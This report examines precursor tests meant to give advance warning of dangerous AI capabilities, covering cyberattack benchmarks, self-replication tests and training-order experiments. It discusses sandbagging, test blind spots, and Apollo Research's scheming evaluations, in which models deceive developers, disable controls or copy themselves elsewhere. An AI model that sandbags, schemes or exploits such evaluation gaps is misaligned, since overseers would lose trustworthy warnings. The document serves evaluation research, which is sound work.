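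The numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a developer needs sensitive tests above the threshold as well as below it. The single scale is questionable because it assumes that developers can rank tests by severity and that models pass them in that order. One way this could go badly, according to Bova and colleagues, is that danger might follow an S-shaped curve, staying low while general ability grows and then rising steeply.

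### How much lead time is enough

Maintenance engineers have long worked with a similar problem. A bearing that is going to fail often vibrates first, and they call the time between the first detectable sign and the failure the P-F interval (for "potential failure" and "functional failure"). The RCM Handbook, a guide to reliability-centred maintenance, requires this interval to be longer than the time between inspections and to leave enough time for the repair. For precursor tasks the rule becomes:

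lead time ≥ time between tests + preparation time

Suppose the lead time is six months, tests run every four months, and safeguards take five months to build. In the worst case, a model line passes the precursor just after a test. The developer finds out four months later and has two months left, three fewer than it needs. In the best case, the developer finds out at once and has a month to spare. If the line is equally likely to pass the precursor at any point between tests, the developer has a one in four chance of having enough time.

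Testing every month would be barely enough, as would cutting the preparation time to two months. But the handbook points out that even with continuous monitoring, which reduces the inspection interval to zero, the repair still has to be scheduled. A developer that needs five months to prepare needs five months of lead time no matter how often it tests. It may need more, because preparation starts only when managers accept that the alert is real. One concern Bova and colleagues list is that a company facing a deadline will dismiss early warnings as false positives.

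Engineers also have more cases to learn from than AI developers do. Reliabilityweb's *rcm on condition task interval determination* lists a reasonably consistent P-F interval as one of its conditions, and a maintenance team can check this on many similar parts. Barnett and Thiergart point out that AI developers may build only a few generations of models before one is dangerous. That would give developers little evidence of how long the interval is or how much it varies.

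### What a silent test is worth

When a precursor test gives no warning, how much safer should a developer feel? That depends on how often the test would have been silent anyway. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

chance of T after silence = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Here p is the chance, before the test, that the model has the threshold capability T, m is the miss rate (how often the test fails to flag a model that has T), and f is the false-alarm rate. For simplicity, we assume every model either has T or is far from it.

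Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have T, so p is 10%. If the false-alarm rate is 30%, the test gives no warning for 630 of the 900 models without T. The miss rate determines how many of the 100 models with T also get no warning.

| Result of the test | Models with T | Models without T | Chance that such a model has T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, miss rate 20% | 20 | 630 | 3.1% |
| Silent, miss rate 50% | 50 | 630 | 7.4% |
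| Silent, miss rate 70% | 70 | 630 | 10% |
| Warning, miss rate 20% | 80 | 270 | 23% |

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing. If the test gives no warning, that risk falls by about two-thirds when the test misses one dangerous model in five, but only to 7.4% when it misses half of them. At a miss rate of 70%, the test is equally likely to give no warning whether or not the model is dangerous, so the result is worthless. The company's managers would receive the same report of no warning in each case, which can falsely reassure them because they don't see the miss rate. Researchers can estimate that rate only from models for which they have both a precursor score and a result on the target.

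The remaining risk also depends on the starting risk. If the developer already thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has T, the risk is still 22% after the better test gives no warning. The same result on the same test may therefore be much less reassuring today than it was two model generations ago.

Developers usually run several tests, but a second test that gives no warning adds less evidence if it tends to fail when the first one does. Suppose two tests each have a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, and neither gives a warning. If their errors are independent, the risk falls from 10% to 0.9%. If the second test always gives the same result as the first, the risk falls only to 3.1%, the same as after one test. Real tests fall somewhere in between, because the same fault can keep many of them from giving a warning. A model that refuses dangerous requests may refuse all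 of them. Testers who use a poor scaffold in one task will probably use it in the next. A model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, has a reason to do so on every test of the same danger.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, found this overlap in its tests of situational awareness. Nine of the eleven tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. If each test missed a dangerous model half the time, eleven independent tests would all miss it once in 2,048 cases, while three would all miss it once in eight.

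They also asked how much more likely each group of results would be if the company's claim were true than if it were false, as in Bayes' rule. They gave no figures because they thought any would be too subjective. The failures moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do the tasks in the tests. The same failures only weakly supported the claim that mattered for safety, that the model lacked the stealth and awareness to cause harm in use, because a model could also fail through lack of persistence or skill with tools.

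## How published task suites choose component skills

A model's failure on a task is better evidence of safety when the designers can trace the task to a step in a real threat. Google DeepMind has published this reasoning in detail for its cybersecurity tests. For its AI research tests, it used a much shorter process because there were no past disasters to study.

### From real attacks to the key skills benchmark

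For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) combined a catalogue of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, compiled by Google's threat analysts, with other records of security incidents. From these they picked seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about. They favoured types that were common, did serious damage and looked likely to get easier with AI.

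The team then used the Cyberattack Chain, a standard description by the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages. To find out which stages hold attackers back, it asked ten offensive security experts at Google about thirteen damaging attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the days of work and other spending that a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each stage without AI. The team converted the days into dollars, using a salary of $500,000, and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

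| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck, out of 13 | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malicious software) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance (learning about the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation (using a weakness to break in) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery (getting the software to the target) | 4 | 8.3% |
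| Command and control (directing it from outside) | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3.2% |

These are rough figures from ten people at one company, and a single case can change them a lot. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000.

For the tests themselves, the team chose 50 hacking puzzles from the private library of an outside firm, Pattern Labs. Because the puzzles were not public, models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. Two of them only check that a model can follow instructions. The other 48 are easy (8), medium (28) or hard (12), and later Google DeepMind reports group the skills they test into four areas:

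- Reconnaissance means finding information and applying it to a security problem.
- Tool development means writing software made for cybersecurity.
- Tool usage means handling common and specialist tools to get routine steps done.
- Operational security means staying hidden during and after an operation.

Designers who had relied on the cost survey alone might have left out operational security. Rodriguez and colleagues say it matters mainly in later stages such as installation and command and control, which were the two cheapest in the survey. But a stage-by-stage estimate can easily understate the effort of staying hidden, because that effort is spread over the whole attack. The team had also reviewed each type of attack separately and listed avoiding detection as an obstacle in several of them.

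### From a score to an alert

In 2025 the threshold capability was help that would cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. The cost survey offers a way to connect this to individual skills. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), experts estimated both the cost of each stage and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. If s is a stage's share of the cost and a is the fraction that AI takes over at negligible expense, then:

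total saving = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s₇a₇

Cutting the cost to a tenth means saving 90%. On the average shares in the table, a model that did all the weaponization for free would save 36%, and it would have to take over the five most expensive stages completely to save 90%. A model could therefore excel at one key skill and still be well short of the threshold, which leaves room for an earlier alert. The shares vary a good deal between attacks, though, and one skill could be enough in an attack where one stage dominates the cost.

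The benchmark doesn't measure these savings directly. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed measuring how much time a model saves, how much expertise its user still needs and how easily it can repeat a task on many targets, but the results they published were success rates. A model that solves half of the reconnaissance puzzles has not necessarily automated half of reconnaissance, so someone still has to judge how much a model with a given score would save an attacker.

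Google DeepMind judges results partly against an internal alert score set in advance. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes alert thresholds as "significantly below" the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), whereas the company's 2026 framework places them only "marginally earlier". The card does not give the alert score, but a model that solved 4 of the 12 hard puzzles set off the alert.

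Google DeepMind uses different tasks to decide whether a model has reached the CCL itself, and security experts review the results before the company decides. Most of the original puzzles cover a single bottleneck, such as writing code to exploit a known weakness. The company expected these puzzles to become too easy for models and had the same outside firm help build 13 harder challenges, each simulating a whole attack with several stages in sequence. Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert score in November 2025 but failed all 13 challenges, which supported the company's conclusion that the model was still below the CCL.

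### From an abstract threat to a borrowed benchmark

For AI research, Google DeepMind starts from much vaguer threats. It worries that automated research could help malicious groups develop dangerous AI, make developers dependent on systems they can't trust, concentrate power, or speed up progress until institutions can't keep pace. It considers these threats too abstract, uncertain and new to model with numbers, so it set the critical capability levels (CCLs) by overall judgement.

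For one of its tests, Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a public benchmark from METR, instead of building its own. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning problems that take human experts several hours each. In one, the model being tested has to speed up a fine-tuning program without changing the model it produces. Google DeepMind uses five of the seven problems because the other two need internet access, which it does not allow in these tests for security reasons.

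RE-Bench turns the results of very different problems into a common score:

normalised score = (model's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

A model scores 0 if it does no better than the poor starting solution it receives, and 1 if it matches the solution written by the problem's author. It has 32 hours per problem, which testers can divide into, say, 16 attempts of two hours each. On most problems, the model's score comes from its best attempt.

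Google DeepMind's alert threshold is a specific average score on the problems. *Gemini 2.5* explains that the company set it above human performance because the problems are short and require little knowledge of a wider project, and it expects AI systems to match humans especially early on such work. METR's template for smaller developers instead recommends alert scores well below those of human experts.

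An alert threshold above human level or a lower one can be reasonable, depending on how much of the dangerous job a test leaves out. If RE-Bench covers an easy part of AI research, a model could match humans on it and still have a lot to learn, so a lower threshold would raise a false alarm. But nobody has measured how much is left to learn. If models pick up the rest of the job quickly, an alert set above human level leaves little or no safety buffer.

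The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) is structured more like the key skills benchmark. It divides self-replication, in which an AI system makes and runs copies of itself, into obtaining computing power, obtaining model weights, replicating and persisting. A system would need all four abilities to spread and survive on its own, so failure at any one is evidence that it couldn't do so without a human accomplice to fill the gap.

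### The choices every designer makes

Designers first have to decide which steps to test, which depends on who they think will attack. The Google survey assumed a skilled professional, but a novice might struggle with stages that cost a professional almost nothing. The survey also measured costs to human attackers. This is the right measure if the danger is a model that helps them, since they save the most where they now spend the most. It is less suitable if the danger is a model that attacks on its own, because the model could get stuck at a stage that makes up 3% of a human attacker's costs.

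Even experts who agree on the threat may choose different steps. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists five abilities as strong indicators that a model has reached a cyber threshold:

- planning attacks
- discovering new zero-day flaws
- developing complex malware
- gaining further access inside a system
- attacking a well-defended target autonomously from start to finish

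The list does not include staying hidden, which is one of Google DeepMind's four key skills. It does include autonomous attack, but that ability is nearly the threshold capability itself, so a developer who waited for it to appear would get very little warning.

A test of the wrong step can miss a dangerous model. In its earlier report on assessments, the Frontier Model Forum gives the example of thinking up new biological threats, which experts agree is a bottleneck. A model that is bad at this could still help an attacker in ways the test does not cover. Attackers could also combine a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at carrying them out, and get past obstacles that would have stopped either model alone. Testers who examine one model at a time would not see this.

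The size of the safety buffer depends on how smooth designers expect progress to be. Google DeepMind relies on an assumption that Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, call approximate continuity. They expect no large, sudden jump in general ability as long as computing power, research effort and other inputs grow fairly gradually. They make no assumption about how much progress can happen in a month. They also think AI will plausibly accelerate AI research, which would shorten the lead time a given buffer provides.

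Smooth growth in average ability is also not enough to make an alert reliable, since a change in training can still make one dangerous skill jump.

To fix the alert score, designers need something to compare it with. The Frontier Model Forum describes three sources for biological and similar risks:

- Human experts provide a natural reference point. If a novice with a model's help performs well below expert level on the key technical tasks, developers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that people with much less than expert skill are not dangerous enough to matter.
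- Realistic simulations of a threat can show what score on the component tasks goes with success in the larger exercise. This is the most direct evidence, but such simulations are expensive and still rare.
- Where neither is available, experts use their judgement and add a safety margin.

Developers can also compare a new model with an earlier one that they judged safe. All these methods are sensitive to chance when there are few tasks. With 12 hard puzzles, each puzzle accounts for about 8 percentage points of the score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that Deep Think, a version built for harder reasoning, solved 4 of the 12, while *Gemini 2.5* reports 6 for the ordinary Pro model. An alert score of 5 would have flagged the Pro model and missed Deep Think, which had better results on mathematics and coding.

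Test schedules usually combine a regular interval with special triggers. Google DeepMind tested Deep Think in full because its abilities differed so much from those of earlier Gemini 2.5 models. An alert can also change the schedule for a single danger. After the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model set off the cyber alert, the company repeated some of the cyber tests on the next version, released in May 2025. It did not repeat the tests for other dangers, reasoning that since the first model had stayed below those alert thresholds, its successor would not exceed the CCL so soon. If an alert threshold were set too high, developers would therefore miss the warning and also have a reason to run fewer tests.

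Finally, designers decide what tools a model gets and how many times it may try. Google DeepMind counts a puzzle as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the puzzle in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a puzzle only 2% of the time has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts, 64% in 50 and 98% in 200. Allowing many attempts is useful for early warning because it reveals a skill while it is still unreliable, and because a patient attacker could also try many times. But scores are hard to compare when models get different numbers of attempts. In the tests reported in *Gemini 2.5*, the new Pro model had 30 to 50 attempts at each puzzle and the other models had 10 to 30, so some of its apparent progress may have come from the extra attempts. By November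 2025, Google was allowing up to 200 attempts and had added web search.

How testers combine attempts can matter just as much. The May 2025 model card reports Gemini 2.5 Pro's average performance on RE-Bench as roughly 10–30% of that of human experts. The same card gives an average normalised score of 0.73 after the company recalculated its results using METR's method, which takes the best of many runs. The two figures use different measures, but a reader who saw only the first would think the model much further from an alert than a reader who saw only the second.

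Comparisons between companies are harder still. According to a table of developers' tests by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a terminal, a code editor and standard security testing tools. Rodriguez and colleagues allowed their model 30 shell commands per puzzle. The Frontier Model Forum says that without a standard for such choices, results from different developers are difficult to compare. An alert score therefore means little unless the developer also fixes the tools and number of attempts allowed.

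### What a design can establish

Rodriguez and colleagues give good reasons to think that their tasks matter in real attacks, and readers can check most of the steps they took to turn incident records into puzzles. Their design does not show that models will pass these tasks before they can run a whole attack. The team tested only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only on the component tasks.

Even that single test suggests that human costs are a poor guide to the order in which models learn skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 30% of attempts at malware development, which falls largely within the most expensive stage for humans. It succeeded in only 6% of attempts at exploiting vulnerabilities, although exploitation made up less than 10% of the human cost. It did best at operational security, with 40%, perhaps because those puzzles depended less on long sequences of exactly correct commands.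 To find out which skills come first, researchers have to follow models as they learn or give successive generations the same component and whole-attack tests.

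## Experiments on the order in which models learn skills

Some developers of open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same tests to see which skill appears first. This is the most direct check on the assumption behind precursor tasks, but the skills in these studies are harmless and mostly very simple, such as putting a word into capitals.

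### Simple tasks and their combinations

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers took about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens (short pieces of text) of training. Of their 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, adding two numbers, translating a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 each chain two or three simple operations, so the researchers knew in advance which operations each task required. They counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model got more than a fixed share of answers, usually 80%, exactly right.

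In one composite task, the model sees a few examples in its prompt, then the word "run", and has to answer "RUNNING". The parts are forming the "-ing" form and changing to capitals. Suppose a model first passes 80% on capitals after 40 billion tokens and on "-ing" forms after 120 billion. (These numbers are invented.) There are then several possible results for the composite:

- If the model passes it after 200 billion tokens, both parts came first, and a developer watching them had 80 billion tokens of notice.
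- If the model passes it at 120 billion, the composite arrived at the same checkpoint as its slower part. This still fits the researchers' hypothesis, which says only that parts come no later than the whole, but the slower part gave no notice.
- If the model passes it at 80 billion, the composite came before one of its parts, and a developer who tested only "-ing" forms would have had a miss.
- If the model passes it at 20 billion, it came before both.

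In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it came before one part, and in 3 it came before both. (The suite has only 38 composites, and the paper does not explain what the 76 cases are.) These exceptions make up 29% of cases, even though the researchers had built every composite out of known parts. Developers who split a cyberattack into skills are much less certain of its parts.

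The order was similar from model to model. Models first learned to copy and to work out whom a pronoun refers to in easy sentences. They then learned to change case, then to produce word forms such as plurals, then to translate, and finally to do many harder tasks. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The order was mostly similar even between models from different families, trained on different text. Tasks that a model never learned were tied for last place, so the similarity partly reflects which tasks were too hard for most of the models.

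The agreement depended on counting a skill as emerging at a fixed score. When Liu and colleagues instead used half of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. A model whose best score is 10% would pass that threshold at 5%, before it could do the task in any useful sense. Developers who want an alert threshold to mean the same thing for different models should therefore use a fixed score.

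### How a whole can appear before its part

All three composites that models learned before both of their parts involved finding a first letter. Liu and colleagues don't explain this, but their examples suggest a possible cause. The simple test asks for the first letter of a sentence such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites ask for the first letter of a single word. A model might be able to find the first letter of a word but be confused by a sentence. If so, the simple test measured something harder than the step the composite needed.

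Models can solve some composite tasks without one of the skills the task seems to require. If the task is to reverse a word and give the first letter of the result, "Afghanistan" becomes "n", and a model that can't reverse words can still answer by giving the last letter of the original. If the task is to translate an English word into Spanish and give the first letter, the answer for "hello" is "h", from "hola", and a model that knows no Spanish can get it right by giving the first letter of "hello". Designers of dangerous-capability tests who treat a skill as necessary because human attackers use it could likewise miss a model that succeeds without it.

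Small tests add some noise. The test of capital letters has 26 items, one for each letter, so a single answer is worth almost 4 percentage points and can move the date of emergence by a checkpoint.

### What the order can and cannot predict

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the learning curve of a composite task without using its scores. For each task, they computed a "function vector", a numerical summary of the model's internal activity while it does the task. They then predicted the composite's accuracy at each checkpoint from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. On average, the predictions were off by about 11 percentage points when those tasks included other composites, and by about 24 points when they included only simple tasks.

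The predictions from simple tasks still followed the shape of the curves fairly well, and most of the extra error was in their height. This suggests that the composites share something that none of the simple tasks measures, perhaps the ability to chain operations at all. Developers who test a model only on component precursors that leave this out may not be able to judge how well it would do on the whole task.

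The method also doesn't give developers the kind of forecast they need. The researchers computed each vector only from prompts the model had answered correctly, so they can't apply the method to a task the model can't yet do.

Knowing that models learn skills in a consistent order also gives little indication of when they will learn them. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, reused 17 of the simple and composite tasks with a small model of 254 million parameters. They trained one copy on formal logic before giving it any ordinary text. In runs of about 100 billion tokens, this copy reached an average accuracy of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a copy without the logic training.

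The difference barely showed in perplexity, a general measure of progress based on how badly a model predicts new text. The model trained on logic and another trained first on bracket-matching puzzles both finished with a perplexity of 11.074, but the first averaged 87.4% accuracy on the tasks and the second 80.3%. A developer using perplexity as a correlated indicator would have thought them equally capable. Cheng and colleagues ran each full training condition only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

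### Why parts and combinations might arrive together

Liu and colleagues build on two theories that give different reasons to doubt that there will always be a gap. Michaud and colleagues (2023) propose that a model learns many separate skills, which they call quanta, each fairly suddenly. It first learns the skills that most reduce its overall prediction error. The total error falls smoothly because it is the sum of many small jumps. This would explain why the overall training curve is so little help in predicting when a model will learn any one skill.

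The theory usually treats skills as independent. A skill's place in the order then depends on how useful it is for predicting text, not on whether it is part of another skill. A model could learn a combination of skills that is common in the training data before it learns one of the component skills that is rare on its own.

In Arora and Goyal's (2023) theory, a fall in a model's prediction error implies that its competence at groups of skills emerges at the same rate as its competence at single skills. If this held for dangerous capabilities, developers would face Barnett and Thiergart's worst case, where no model ever has the precursor skill without the target skill. The experiments by Liu and colleagues are evidence against the strongest reading of the theory, because many composites lagged behind their parts. But their count of 54 also includes ties, and their checkpoints are tens of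 billions of tokens apart, which is too far to show whether two skills emerged together or only close together.

### Forecasting one skill from its mechanism

Measuring the gap more precisely requires many training runs, frequent tests and a skill whose workings are already understood. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* meets these requirements by studying how models learn to copy repeated patterns. If a text contains "blue kite" and later "blue" again, a model with this skill predicts "kite" next. It does so with two attention heads, which are parts of the network that move information between positions in the text. The first head attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "kite" carries the record "blue". When "blue" appears again, the second head locates the word carrying that record and copies it. The first head is therefore a component precursor, and researchers can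 measure it inside the network before the model can copy anything.

The study trained 30 small networks that differed only in their random starting point. They learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The time at which the first head formed predicted the order in which the networks learned to copy almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It gave a median of 975 steps' notice, about 15% of the training a network needed to learn to copy. An alarm based on the ordinary training error, with its threshold chosen in hindsight, ranked the networks equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, because it detected the change as it happened. The correlation alone would not have shown this difference in notice.

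The study used 15 of the networks to set a range for when copying would appear, meant to be right 90% of the time. The range was 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and it was right for all 15 of the remaining networks. The study then fixed the rule before applying it to new runs, where it was right for 10 out of 10 wider networks and 9 out of 10 networks learning a different artificial language.

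A fixed number of steps turned out not to be the real pattern. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, made the gap 2.27 times as long. What stayed roughly constant was the proportion:

time of emergence ≈ 1.19 × time of the alarm

If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the best estimate for when copying appears is step 5,950, with a range in the study of 5,550 to 6,800. This version of the rule was right in all five runs at a learning rate not used to derive it. Under this rule, anything that speeds up learning shortens the warning by the same factor.

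To measure false alarms, the study built 15 networks that could not learn to copy. Ten trained on text with no repetition, so they had nothing to learn copying from, and five had only one layer, which makes this mechanism impossible. The alarm did not go off for any of them. The only false alarms came in the language described earlier, where attending to the previous word was useful even without copying. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same test eliminated those false alarms. In the networks that did learn to copy, this stricter alarm gave a median of 1,900 steps' notice.

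The precursor also came first in public models from three families. The OLMo-2 checkpoint at 1 billion tokens already had the first head but could not copy, and the next checkpoint to show copying was at 21 billion tokens. Public models can't show whether the forecasts work for individual runs, because developers usually release only one run of each design.

### What stands between this and a frontier model

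The author acknowledges that the method is far from ready for use on the largest models. The study covers one skill, copying, in networks small enough to train on a single graphics card. Researchers already knew the mechanism behind copying, but they know of no similar mechanism for most dangerous capabilities. Developers also train each frontier model only once, so they have no set of runs for calibrating a forecast and no runs in which the capability was deliberately blocked. The author considers a library of blocked runs the most useful thing developers could take from the work. The proportion of 1.19 is also unexplained and could differ for other skills or designs.

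The study also shows why developers can't rely on just any internal signal that changes early. In its experiments on other small networks, one signal that required no knowledge of the mechanism seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning. In a later check, it gave false alarms on new runs and turned out to be detecting mainly the researchers' own changes to training.

Even a forecast that worked this well might not leave enough time. If a dangerous skill appeared on the last day of a 100-day training run, a proportionally early alarm would come about 16 days before it, but safeguards take months to build. A developer could still hold back the finished model until its safeguards were ready, but for dangers that begin during training or internal use, 16 days might only be enough to stop the run.

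*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests an alarm that gave even less notice. It monitors for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. The study set the danger level at a misalignment rate of 6%. In the 24 runs where the alarm went off and misalignment reached that level, the alarm came early in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and late in 4, so the median notice was zero steps. The alarm never went off in the 12 runs that stayed harmless, so it detected misalignment reliably but usually not in advance.

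### When reinforcement learning changes the order

The models in these studies mostly learned by predicting text or copying examples. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Switching to reinforcement learning can change which skills a model learns first, even on the same task.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on a number puzzle. Given 4, 3, 2 and 2, for instance, the model has to make 16, and one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. Under reinforcement learning, models mastered balanced solutions, which combine two pairs of numbers, before lopsided ones. The hardest solutions had the form A / (B − C / D), where a model writing from left to right has to commit to the division before it has worked out what to divide by. When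 the researchers had a model always write the operation first, the extra difficulty of these solutions mostly disappeared.

They then trained the smallest model on correct answers to the same puzzles, without letting it explore. It mastered the puzzle types in exactly the opposite order. This comparison rests on one training run and a looser standard of mastery, 50% instead of 80%. Still, it suggests that an order observed under one training method may not hold under another. If a developer switched from training on example answers to reinforcement learning, its model could learn the target task before the precursor task.

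Timing depends on which other tasks the developer includes. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse a simplified model that can already do each single step and has to learn to chain them. If q is roughly the chance of getting one step right, then for a task of L steps:

chance of success ≈ qᴸ

| Chance of getting one step right | Success on 5 steps | Success on 45 steps |
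|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 95% | 64% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 96% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% looks like modest progress on the short task, but it turns near-total failure into frequent success on the long one. The effect is stronger under reinforcement learning because a model that almost never succeeds at the long task gets almost no useful reward from it. If the training tasks get longer gradually, progress on each one helps with the next, and ability grows steadily. Huang and colleagues prove that if there is a large gap between the short and long tasks, the model masters the short ones, makes almost no progress on the long ones for an extended period, and then improves on them abruptly. They saw similar plateaus and late jumps when training on multiplication problems with large gaps in the number of digits.

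A precursor test based on the short task would give a warning well in advance, but a company might not believe it. After a long period with no change on the target, the company could decide the warning was a false alarm and raise its alert threshold, as Google DeepMind's framework allows, shortly before performance on the target jumped.

### Parts without the whole, and the whole without a part

A precursor can also be present for a long time without the target appearing, and then only a little training may be needed. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small language models two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit. Applying both in turn changes 41726 to 17264 and then to 47264. The composite problems require two to four operations in a row. After different kinds of preparation, every model went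 through the same reinforcement learning on composite problems. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Preparation | Can move / can add, tested alone | Composite success before reinforcement learning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving only | 100% / 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moving, then 300 composite examples | 97% / 0% | 0.3% | 17% |
| Both operations | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both, then 100 composite examples | 100% / 100% | 6% | 45% |
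| Both, then 300 composite examples | 100% / 100% | 75% | 99% |

After mastering both operations, two of the three models still solved no composite problems, either before or after reinforcement learning. At that point, a precursor test of the two operations would have looked like a false alarm. But 300 examples of the composite raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 0% to 75%, before any reinforcement learning. Whether the gap between precursor and target was large or very small depended on what the developer did next, which no test of the model could have shown.

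The third model, Gemma-3-1B, went from 0% to 48% through reinforcement learning alone. It had failed all 150 test problems beforehand, and even 64 attempts at each gave no sign that it would improve. Qu later found that before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, and reinforcement learning could build on those rare successes.

The row with 300 composite examples but no separate training in adding shows the opposite failure. All three models prepared this way scored 0% or 1% on adding when tested alone, yet sometimes used it correctly inside a composite problem. After reinforcement learning, they succeeded in 17% to 40% of attempts at the composites. A developer who ruled out the composite because the models failed at adding would have been wrong. The miss came from how adding was tested, since a correct answer to the composite requires it.

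*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests that companies could close the gap without intending to. Reinforcement learning on single skills gave little or no improvement on chains of different skills. Training on the chains improved performance on them, and it left the models about as good at the single skills as training on those skills directly. Developers of AI agents have reason to train on whole jobs, and doing so may improve both the single skills and the ability to combine them.

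All these reinforcement learning experiments used artificial tasks, and the models in the main experiments by Qu and by Park and colleagues had at most 7 billion parameters. Frontier models start reinforcement learning with far more skills and train on a much wider range of problems. These differences might fill in the gaps between easy and hard tasks and make progress smoother. They would also give the models more ways to solve a problem without the skill a tester has in mind.

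For these models, a useful precursor suite would test both whether a model has each skill and whether it can switch between them. Qu proposes a "handoff curve" that could help. Testers give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how often it finishes the rest. A model that scores zero on a ten-step task but usually finishes it when given the first two steps is much closer to the target than its score suggests.

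## Comparing precursor and target scores across finished models

Researchers can also back-test precursors on finished commercial models by giving each model both the precursor tasks and a test of the target. The most direct published back-test of this kind is *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) by Apollo Research, a lab that tests AI models for scheming. Apollo calls it a research note, less rigorous than a paper, and advises readers not to draw broad conclusions from it.

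### The tasks and the models

In May 2024, Apollo Research built two sets of precursor tasks for skills it considered necessary for scheming, and used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first set tests self-reasoning, the ability of a model to reason about itself. In one task, the model has to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter scrambles the word, so the model has to notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. The second set tests theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what somebody else knows. In one task, the model has to order items for a party where the user will learn their baby's sex. The model finds the answer in a doctor's email, and has to delete two emails and choose its own words carefully so that the user doesn't find out early.

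The target tests, which measure "in-context scheming", followed in December 2024. In these tests, a model receives a goal and then discovers while working that its developers or users want something else. Testers record whether the model deceives those people or undermines their controls to reach its goal.

Every task has an easy, a medium and a hard version, which differ in how many hints the model gets. In the email task, the easy version tells the model that it must disable a filter and which file to edit. The medium version suggests printing the phrase first and looking for whatever blocks it, and the hard version gives no hint. The scheming tests work similarly. In one, the easy prompt tells the model to consider whether its goals match its developers' and suggests copying itself to another machine if they don't. The medium prompt leaves out the suggestion, and the hard prompt only tells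 the model to achieve its goal at all costs.

For the back-test, the lab set up 22 models as simple agents, ran each one 100 times on every test and recorded how often it succeeded.

### What the scores showed

Apollo Research first checked whether models scored lower on harder versions of the tasks. Models did better on the easy version than on the medium one for 75.9% of the precursor tasks, and worse for 8.3%. For the scheming tasks, the figures were 55.3% and 7.9%. Scores on the remaining tasks in both groups were equal. Ties were much more common between medium and hard, because many models scored zero on both. The lab took this as an early sign that its hardest precursor tasks were too hard compared with the scheming tests.

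It then compared both sets of scores with an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursors and 0.412 for scheming. Squared, these correlations mean that general ability accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in precursor scores and 17% of the variation in scheming scores. The scheming correlation fell just short of statistical significance, which required about 0.42 with 22 models, so a larger sample might have confirmed a modest link.

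A precursor should be easier than its target, so models should score higher on it. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. The lab also used regression to predict scheming scores from precursor scores, both within and across difficulty levels, but the precursor scores explained little of the variation. When the precursor and scheming test had the same difficulty level, prediction was best at the easy level. The lab judged its easy versions somewhat useful and its hard versions neutral or misleading.

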